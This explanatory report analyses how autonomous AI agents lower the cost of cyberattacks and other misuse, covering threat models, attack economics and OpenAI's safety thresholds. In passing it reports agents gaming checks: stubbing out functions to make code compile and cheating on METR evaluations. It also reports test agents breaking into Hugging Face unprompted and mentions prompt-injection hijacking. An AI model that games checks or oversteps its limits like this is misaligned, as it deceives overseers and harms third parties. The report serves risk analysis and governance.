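# Misuse of AI agents that carry out whole technical workflows with little human oversight

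## Background: workflows, operators and misuse

An AI agent is an AI model, connected to tools, that plans and takes many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe such systems as working with "only limited or intermittent human oversight". Companies use them to write software and run routine business tasks. The same abilities also help people who want to break into computer networks or develop weapons. Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. An agent's operator is the person who directs it.

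Early worries about misuse centred on what a chatbot might tell someone, but an agent can also do the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted a series of cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI itself executed or coordinated the attack in most of the operations described. This finding comes from the company's own investigations. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the finding does not show how common such operations are.

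### How an agent carries out a long job

An agent's model only produces text. A scaffold (the code, tools, memory and instructions around the model) turns that text into action. The operator states a goal, and the model drafts a plan and outputs a tool call, such as opening a file or running a program. The scaffold executes the call and returns the result, which may be an error message, and the model uses it to choose the next step. This cycle repeats until the work passes a completion test, the budget runs out or the agent stops for help from the operator.

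A workflow is a complete technical job made of linked steps, such as building, testing and running a piece of software. To correct mistakes during a long job, an agent needs a record of earlier work. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once and retains nothing between sessions, so scaffolds save plans, decisions and lists of finished work to files. Later sessions read these files and continue, and other agents can read them too, which lets many agents share one job. In a common arrangement, a lead agent splits the goal into parts, assigns each part to a subordinate agent and merges the results, while other agents check the work.

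### One engineer and about 50 workflows

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days, using a pre-release Anthropic model for much of the job. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have taken a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig.

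He began by discussing with the model, for about three hours, how to translate each pattern, and the model saved the discussion as a guide for other agents. After a trial on three files, the full run covered 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the fixes. The reviewers saw only the proposed change and were told to assume it was wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a summary drawn from Sumner's post, says the translation itself took about two days. None of the code worked at that point. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and, after that, the failing tests.

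Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he had the instructions changed. Later, agents asked to make the code compile replaced functions with empty stand-ins, until he gave the reviewers a stricter rule. He made these corrections to the process but left the agents to repair the code itself, which was more than a million lines long. He also had a test suite with a million assertions that showed the agents automatically whether they had succeeded, and many projects have nothing comparable.

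The developer Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which confirms that the new version is in use. The account of how much supervision it took, however, is Sumner's own.

### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known yardstick is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. In simplified form:

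p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p equals one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its current test suite has too few tasks of that length. Estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The trade publication R&D World reports that the model's horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of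 these figures robust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

The trend in time horizons has held up better than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30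 minutes to 5 hours.

All these tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers real research inside the company, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what agents manage in practice. He has a point about the level of success, but success on real work is also rising fast, having doubled in seven months on the two-to-four-hour tasks.

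METR's November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays from MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This suggests that agents will help with misuse most where a result is easy to check, such as whether a program runs, and least where somebody has to decide what is worth doing.

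### Four degrees of involvement

"AI-assisted" can describe anything from a question about an error message to a week of unattended work. Four degrees separate the cases.

| Degree | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains, suggests and drafts | Takes every action |
| Single-step execution | Carries out one step on instruction | Chooses each step and checks each result |
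| Supervised campaign | Plans and links the steps | Sets the goal and approves key decisions |
| Unattended campaign | Plans, acts and corrects until it finishes or fails | Sets the goal and collects the result |

Most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's account fall under the supervised campaign, including GTG-1002, an espionage operation the company disclosed in November 2025. (A GTG number is Anthropic's label for a group or person it has found misusing its models.) People set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and agents did much of the work in between. GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, is harder to classify. Its workflows covered most stages of its operations, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine their instructions. Parts of that operation ran close to unattended, even though a person chose whom to spy on. The degrees therefore fit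 the stages of an operation better than a whole operation, let alone a model.

### What the human used to contribute

A harmful technical project used to need people at every stage. They supplied the skill and labour for each step, and the judgement to choose a target, notice when a result was wrong and decide whether to go on. The project also depended on their willingness to take part, since anyone an organiser recruits can refuse, drop out or go to the police. Every participant also risks arrest, which deters some people and gives investigators more chances to find the rest.

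Agents take over these contributions unevenly. The Bun port shows how much labour they can replace. On skill, Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. But its examples include a state espionage operator and suspected affiliates of an established extortion group, who may already have been highly skilled, so the cases do not show how far a beginner would get. Agents have been slowest to replace human judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver products in person.

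Fear of prison can deter a human accomplice but not an agent, although developers do train models to refuse harmful requests. An operator with a smaller crew can still be detected. One of the extortion affiliates in Anthropic's account left a server address and several access credentials exposed.

### Two meanings of oversight

"Little oversight" of an agent can mean little operator supervision or little developer monitoring. In operator supervision, the operator checks and steers the agent's work. In developer monitoring, the AI company watches for customers who misuse its models. Operator supervision doesn't protect anyone when the operator is a criminal, even one who reads every line of the agent's output.

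An agent can lack supervision by its operator, monitoring by a company, or both. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight through a company's online service has stopped supervising it, but the company can still examine the requests. An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines. Its operator may steer every step while its developer sees nothing. An unattended agent on such a model has neither kind of oversight.

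Developers' ability to monitor misuse also varies. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers stole a victim company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. When this happens, the service's developer can see the traffic, but it arrives under a legitimate customer's name. Developers cannot publish cases of misuse that they never see, so the published record is biased towards misuse that somebody was able to observe.

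### Hijacked agents and agents acting on their own

Harm caused by an agent is misuse only when a person directs the agent towards harm. In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of an honest operator's agent, typically by planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. This technique is known as prompt injection, and Anthropic lists it among the methods of opportunistic criminals. The hijacker intends harm, but the operator is a victim, and closing the operator's account would not affect the hijacker.

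An agent may also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since reported that its safety and alignment research grew faster after it responded to the incident.

To the company under attack, such a break-in may look much like a criminal's. But there is no malicious customer to find, so the remedy is better training and containment of the agents. The incident is still relevant to misuse, because an operator might deliberately use the abilities that agents show unasked. Some cases will be mixed. If a criminal sends out an unattended agent and it attacks more targets than the criminal named, the criminal has still misused it, because the goal was harmful from the start.

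### Threat models, uplift, bottlenecks and kill chains

A threat model describes who might cause which harm, the steps they would take, and what AI would add at each step. For example, "a small criminal group uses an agent to search stolen files for passwords, which it previously did by hand" specifies an actor, a step and a change, and an investigator can look for evidence of each. "AI could help hackers" is too vague to test. Developers use threat models to set capability thresholds, which are the levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards.

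Uplift is the extra speed, scale or chance of success that an actor gains from AI over the next best tools. Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, which compares the harm done with AI to the harm done without it and looks at speed, scale and depth. If a free tool would have done the job nearly as well, a model can score high compared with having no AI but low compared with the alternatives the actor really had.

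Uplift also depends on which step of a project the agent helps with. The bottleneck is the step that most limits how many people can complete the project. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and an actor has a 90% chance of completing each of four and a 5% chance of completing the fifth. The actor's chance of completing all five is about 3%. If an agent made success certain on the four easier steps, the overall chance would rise only to 5%. If it instead raised only the chance of completing the hard step, to 50%, the overall chance would rise to about 33%.

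Cyberattacks usually follow a sequence of steps called the kill chain, which runs from reconnaissance through gaining entry to theft or damage. Anthropic considers the use of AI along the whole chain a greater danger than its use to write code that exploits a software flaw, the step public discussion often focuses on. It reports that GTG-20006 used AI at every point in its operations, from building target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. This account shows how widely the group used agents, but estimating uplift also requires knowing which step would have stopped the group without them, which the account does not show.

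## What changes when the human does less

A bottleneck limits a single project. The harm to expect in a year from everyone who might attempt such a project is the product of four factors:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cybercrime, sabotage and espionage based on these factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the same factors but merges the first two into a yearly number of attacks. Because the factors are multiplied, modest changes compound. If agents raised each factor by half, expected harm would rise about fivefold.

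Each factor depends on something that people used to supply. The number of actors depends on skill and willing accomplices, so it grows when an agent can replace either. Attempts per actor depend mainly on labour, and one operator can run many agents at once and leave them working overnight. The chance of success could rise or fall, since an agent may do a step better than a beginner would but miss a warning sign that an experienced person would catch. Harm per success depends largely on decisions about whom to attack and what to do once inside, which operators have mostly continued to make themselves.

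Murray and colleagues estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. With the AI of October 2025, estimated total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They attributed the rise to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its increase, so a fourfold rise in the chance of success counts twice as much as a doubling of the number of actors. No factor contributed the most in every scenario, and attempts per actor did not contribute the most in any.

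That last result is surprising, because agents most visibly replace labour. The reasons given were that more attempts expose an attacker to the police and require more infrastructure. But most of these estimates came from language models simulating experts. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small firms. In that scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. The ranking of the factors is therefore weak evidence, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

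Estimates of total losses are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion. The formula is more useful for comparing the same crime with and without agents than for predicting losses.

### The break-even point

An attacker who wants money will keep going only if the payoff from a success, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of an attempt.

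In a hypothetical case, a skilled crew of attackers spends $20,000 on each attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, so it profits only from targets worth more than $200,000. An attacker using an agent spends $500 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, and the threshold drops to $25,000. The agent succeeds a fifth as often, but each attempt costs a fortieth as much, so the break-even point falls by a factor of eight.

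*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical study, gives the same condition from the defender's side. Attacks become unprofitable once the chance of blocking one exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is the attacker's cost and b is the payoff. For a payoff of $200,000, the defender would have to block more than 90% of attacks if each cost $20,000, but more than 99.75% if each cost $500.

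Cheaper attempts change which targets are worth attacking. Criminals have usually had to choose between a laborious attack on one rich victim and the same crude attack on millions of people. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains this choice by calculating the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to use it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers tend to ignore it. If agents cut the fixed cost of finding and exploiting flaws, it becomes worthwhile to attack obscure software and small organisations with unusual systems that no criminal would have spent a week learning.

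Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimates fit this account. They estimate that as AI improves, more attackers go after small companies, while the number going after large ones barely changes. In their scenarios for attacks on infrastructure, however, the number of attackers grows more for large targets than for small ones, so the pattern may not extend beyond ordinary crime.

The break-even calculation also leaves out the victim's losses. A firm that can pay only a small ransom may lose records that it cannot replace, so harm does not necessarily fall in proportion to the attacker's payoff. The calculation hardly applies to spies or political activists, who can operate at a loss. Agents matter to these attackers because a fixed budget can cover more targets.

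### Long chains of steps

If an agent carries out a twelve-step workflow and each step succeeds 90% of the time, it completes the whole workflow only 28% of the time (0.9 to the power of 12). Suppose the agent can notice when a step fails and retry it once, with an independent 90% chance of success. Each step then fails only 1% of the time, and the agent completes the workflow 89% of the time, even though it is no better at any single attempt.

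Alternative routes help in a similar way. Anterola and colleagues model entry to a network as a step that succeeds if any one route works, so two independent routes that each have a 20% chance of working would give a 36% chance of getting in.

Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid if each 90% is the chance of success once all the earlier steps have succeeded. The retry calculation makes the stronger assumption that attempts are independent, and real retries often aren't. An agent that misread a problem has the same training and saved notes when it retries, so it may well misread the problem again. If retries fixed only half of the failures, each step would succeed 95% of the time and the workflow 54%. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, for instance by locking an account or alerting the defender. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between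 stages. In the models of Murray and colleagues, each stage either succeeds or fails, so they omit the case of an attacker who gets in but leaves identifying traces.

Real cases rarely show how correlated an attacker's failures were. Anthropic describes a criminal who tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and failed on every one. The same obstacle may have blocked all the routes, but thirteen independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would also all fail about a quarter of the time.

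A person can interrupt an agent's repeated errors because they know different things from the agent. Which steps the person checks matters more than how often they check. In a hypothetical workflow, the agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of ten easy steps but only 50% of the time on each of two hard ones, where its retries repeat the same mistake. A run costs $500, and each check costs $100 of the operator's time. A check raises the success rate to 90% on a hard step and 100% on an easy one.

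| Steps the operator checks | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 500 dollars | about 2,200 dollars |
| The two hard steps | 73% | 700 dollars | about 960 dollars |
| All twelve steps | 81% | 1,700 dollars | about 2,100 dollars |

Ten extra checks raise the success rate by eight percentage points and more than double the cost of each success. They would also limit the number of attempts, because one person can follow only so many agents.

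At least one well-documented operator, the espionage group GTG-1002, seems to have divided the work this way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a paper by Anthropic employees, reports that the group's agents explored networks and gathered data without waiting for instructions, but a person directed the final download. A person who appears only two or three times in a long log may still be making the decisions the operation depends on.

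### When a low success rate is enough

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that people are wrong to take comfort from how often agents fail. An agent can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, so its operator can profit even if nearly every attempt fails. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about invented results: if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

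In the earlier example, the skilled crew spent 20,000 dollars on one attempt with a 10% chance of success. For the same amount, the agent's operator can make 40 attempts, each with a 2% chance. If the 40 targets are unrelated, the operator has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

One AI agent roughly broke even in a simulated test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In October 2025, Anthropic ran two agents against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws and produced attacks worth 3,694 dollars. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 used 3,476 dollars in model fees, which left 218 dollars before other expenses, even though it succeeded on only about 0.07% of the contracts.

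*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested five agents on 22 past smart-contract thefts, with up to six hours each. None produced a profitable attack in 110 trials, although the best agent had scored 61.1% on the tidier tasks of an existing benchmark. The agents often did not know how one contract depended on others, or could not link the many steps that a theft required.

But 110 failures are too few to rule out a success rate that would cover an attacker's costs. If the trials were independent, they are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%, and the GPT-5 agent covered its costs at 0.07%. Success rates published a few months later were also much higher. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), which also uses real smart-contract vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploitation at 37 cents a case. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at 4.45 dollars, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only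 20.2% at 14.92 dollars, so spending more did not reliably produce better results. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase reflects better agents. Smart contracts are also unusually favourable to attackers, because a successful theft pays out at once and the agent can see whether it worked.

The cheap-attempts argument depends on failure costing no more than the attempt. But a failed break-in can alert defenders, expose the attacker's servers or give investigators a lead. Suppose each 500-dollar attempt also carries a 1% risk of losing 50,000 dollars' worth of equipment and accounts. The average attempt then costs 1,000 dollars, and the break-even point doubles from 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. An easily detected attempt can also make others fail, because a defender who notices it may close the same gap everywhere.

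The argument is weaker still when the attacker cannot choose among many victims. A spy service that wants one ministry's files gains nothing by attacking 39 other organisations, and repeated failures may alert the ministry. An operation that depends on surprise may get only one attempt, so if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the whole operation does too.

Physical steps impose another limit. Dubber and Lazar (2025) observe in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that physical autonomous weapons depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, whereas software can copy itself without them. Weapons development faces a similar constraint. An agent can revise a design many times overnight, but each physical trial uses materials and time, and laboratory work adds other difficulties.

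Zhuo and colleagues address part of this objection. They grant that attacks often need stealth, robustness and discipline, and that attackers may distrust unreliable tools. They answer that phishing kits, which help criminals steal passwords with fake messages and websites, were also unreliable at first and still made money at scale. This is a good answer for attackers with thousands of interchangeable victims, the kind Zhuo and colleagues assume from the start, but it does not apply to attacks on a single guarded target.

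### Autonomy and severity

In its report on misuse, Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" because autonomy reduces the cost of an operation and increases its speed and scale, but leaves the potential payoff "largely unchanged". It adds that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it describes. In the formula, autonomy would change the first three factors but not harm per success. Expected harm would still rise because the factors are multiplied together.

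The claim is a good warning against judging danger by how little the operator did. Guru and colleagues provide some support for it. They gave risk scores from 0 to 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Actors who used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable scores, even though the scoring system adds points for interfaces that can automate actions. But the comparison tests autonomy only indirectly, because people who use a coding agent may still supervise it, and 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code.

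By contrast, Guru and colleagues also report that GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques from the MITRE catalogue, a public list of attacker methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors used. They attribute the difference in score to the scaffold that let GTG-1002's agents link the stages of an attack. This is only one case, and they explained it after the fact. The score also combines the actor's intent, the model's contribution and the impact, so it is not a measure of damage done.

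Work by Carlini and colleagues gives better reason to doubt that severity stays constant. They tested whether AI could find more of value in each victim's data, using half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords with a precision above 95%, while a conventional tool found about 300 with a precision just under 70%. The search cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. They calculated that using the model would be profitable if a password were worth more than 40 cents. They also showed that a model could identify private matters suitable for blackmail. An attacker who can afford to tailor extortion to each victim increases the harm from each successful attack as well as the number of attacks.

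Greater scale can also mean greater severity. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. An analyst could record this as one very harmful success or as 200 ordinary ones. The total harm is the same, but only the second method keeps scale separate from severity. Anterola and colleagues assume for simplicity that harm per success is fixed in their main calculations. On the evidence so far, autonomy is a poor measure of how serious an operation is, but it can still make operations more serious.

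### Restraint

Accomplices can refuse or inform, so each extra one makes a plot more likely to fail. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing or informing, the chance that none did would be about 60% with ten accomplices and about 90% with two. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how a smaller crew could increase both the number of plots started and the share completed.

Anthropic's cases show that misuse now takes fewer people. A single French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations linked to European politics and gained internal access to at least 14. The same person built a search service holding tens of millions of rows of personal data that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. A project of that size would once have needed several engineers, any of whom might have objected to its purpose.

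Human staff can create extra work for an organiser. A propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, run by a Russian speaker, used Claude to draft employment contracts that required political loyalty and to write criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The people running it scored the articles against those criteria and asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. An organiser who relied on agents alone would not need to secure the loyalty of staff, score their work or decide whom to dismiss.

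A model's refusal can replace some of the lost restraint. In the same operation, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to get security forces to target them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. A human employee who refused might also have resigned, warned those people or spoken to a journalist. Claude could only decline the request, and the operator moved on to the next one.

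Replacing accomplices with AI agents does not eliminate mistakes. Anthropic notes that operators who delegate to agents often do not understand the systems they are attacking. Such an operator has fewer colleagues who might make mistakes, but also nobody to point out that the agent has left evidence behind.

The evidence for the restraint argument is thin. It consists of a few cases from one company, with no comparison group of similar plots that relied on people and no measured rate at which accomplices refuse or inform. The cases also all involve operators who were caught. These operators replaced people who might have reported them with a service whose provider, Anthropic, could ban their accounts and pass information to the authorities. Using an open-weight model would have let them avoid that oversight as well.

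## Threat models and the thresholds built on them

A threat model sets out which actors to count, what an attempt consists of and where it is likely to fail. Anyone using the four-factor formula has to decide these things before putting numbers into it. Besides the actor, the goal, the steps and what AI adds to each step, a threat model for misuse of agents should include who or what performs each step, the bottleneck that remains once the AI has done its part, and the people or companies who could observe the work. The remaining bottleneck shows a developer where a safeguard could still stop the project, and the list of observers shows who might notice if the safeguard fails.

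For cyberattacks, analysts can take the steps of a threat model from the kill chain. Dubber and Lazar use the defence company Lockheed Martin's version, which has seven stages: reconnaissance, preparing an attack tool, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing lasting access, setting up a channel for commands, and acting on the objective. The last stage covers much of a criminal's work, which a threat model of extortion needs to break into separate steps. An extortionist who has reached a victim's files still has to find something worth paying for, negotiate, and collect the money without getting caught.

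### A lone extortionist

A hypothetical person with ordinary IT skills works alone and plans to copy small firms' private records and demand money for keeping them secret. The plan's five steps would go differently with a chatbot than with an agent.

| Step | With a chatbot | With an agent | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | The person searches, and the chatbot summarises | The agent researches many firms, and the person picks | The AI developer |
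| Enter the network | The person acts on the chatbot's advice | The agent acts and responds to errors | The victim and the AI developer |
| Find valuable records | The person reads the files | The agent searches and sorts them | The victim and the AI developer |
| Demand payment | The chatbot drafts messages, and the person negotiates | The agent drafts and replies, and the person sets the price | The victim, the AI developer, and the police if the victim reports it |
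| Collect the money | The person does it | The person does most of it | Payment services and the police |

A chatbot can give an extortionist explanations and drafts, but the extortionist still has to break into the victim's network. That step is the bottleneck, because they have to carry out advice they only half understand and recognise when it has failed. An agent that can break in for them removes the bottleneck. The remaining limits are collecting the money, which the agent helps with less, and keeping access to a capable model, because its developer may ban the account.

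The agent also saves time, but the work left to the person caps the saving. Suppose each victim takes the extortionist 60 hours with a chatbot, 50 of them spent entering the network and sorting files. If an agent takes over those 50 hours, the extortionist spends ten hours per victim and can attack six times as many. A faster agent would not raise that figure. If the agent also takes over eight of the remaining ten hours, the increase is thirtyfold. In general, when an agent takes over a share s of the operator's time, the number of victims per operator can grow by a factor of at most

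1 / (1 − s)

The last eight hours saved therefore add far more victims than the first 50.

Using an agent also changes who can observe an attack. A chatbot's developer sees only scattered questions, many of which an honest network administrator might ask. When an agent runs on the developer's own service, its plans, actions and results all pass through the model, so the developer could see the intrusion itself and often the victim's name. The developer therefore holds more evidence as the operator hands over more of the work. With an open-weight model, the developer is no longer an observer, which leaves only the victim, the payment services and the police.

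A threat model this specific is useful because evidence can prove it wrong. If it is right, investigators should start to find lone extortionists with many more victims than before. If the number of victims per offender stays flat while agents improve, something else is limiting these offenders, perhaps the difficulty of collecting the money.

### OpenAI's thresholds

Several AI companies have policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that a similar policy from Meta informed its criteria, and that OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

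OpenAI tracks an area of capability most closely when the risk meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path from the AI to the harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of actor who achieves it, so an attack that once took a large team could qualify when one person can run it.

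The lone extortionist meets the conditions on plausibility and measurement but falls far short on severity. Anterola and colleagues estimate all cybercrime worldwide at about $500 billion a year, so a single event that OpenAI would count as severe would be comparable to a large part of that total. OpenAI's thresholds are meant for catastrophes, and it has other safeguards for lesser harms.

Each tracked area has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

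The levels differ in how much they leave to a person:

| Threshold | Wording on human involvement | What a person may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations" against reasonably well-protected targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Choose targets and check results |
| Cyber, Critical | Attacking unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or carrying out novel attacks "given only a high level desired goal" | Start the work or set the goal |
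| Biological and chemical, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat | All the practical work |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enabling "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the full engineering or production cycle "without human intervention" | An expert's work in one case, nothing during the cycle in the other |

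OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model could therefore reach the High level while giving no more help than a free open-weight model available today. But if OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model appearing to add much.

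OpenAI also defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions that amounts to a High-level threat "without being directed by a human". It treats this ability as a subject of research and sets no threshold for it. Its planned response is a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI therefore treats autonomy mainly as a problem of keeping models under control, although the same ability would be useful to a criminal.

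The tracked areas do not include conventional weapons, and nuclear and radiological weapons are only a subject of research. An agent could become very good at designing conventional weapons without crossing any of these thresholds.

### A looser paraphrase and a rewrite

OpenAI does not always describe the Critical cyber threshold in the same way. When it first warned that its Astra model might reach this level, it repeated the threshold's original wording, "without human intervention". *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the finding on 1 September 2026, described a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". This condition is easier to meet, because an operator who approves three decisions in a week has intervened but has not guided each step. Of the four degrees of involvement, the original wording fits only an unattended campaign, while the paraphrase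 also fits a supervised one.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was already under way. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. Most of the changes it described concern isolating and monitoring its own models during training.

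Later announcements continue in that direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model, and reports that the company is working on a framework for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sorts safeguards by stage, from research to public release, and places protection against misuse at the release stage. OpenAI now divides its attention between the old framework's misuse question of how much a model helps someone do harm and what the model might do inside the company.

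### Thresholds in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines to include conduct without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI applies this definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. This financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the company's Preparedness Framework.

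A threshold based on damage from a "single incident" may miss losses that agents spread across many attacks. If criminals use agents to take $1 million from each of 1,000 unrelated firms, they cause as much loss as one billion-dollar attack, but arguably in 1,000 incidents. The break-even calculation suggests that cheaper attempts will lead to many modest attacks like these. A regulator might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but someone would first have to link the attacks.

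OpenAI puts its wording on autonomy under loss of control, a category that includes "autonomous conduct" that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This might cover an agent that an extortionist launches and leaves alone for a week, but probably not one whose every demand the extortionist approves, even if the victims lost just as much. OpenAI's separate category for cyber offence does not require autonomy. It applies when a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they can do, so it would cover a closely supervised agent.

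OpenAI divides cyber offence into three tiers. The top two match the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, except that the middle tier specifies uplift to "small organizations". The lowest tier includes models that give "material technical assistance" to live operations using known methods, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. Much of the misuse that Anthropic has described might therefore not exceed the lowest tier.

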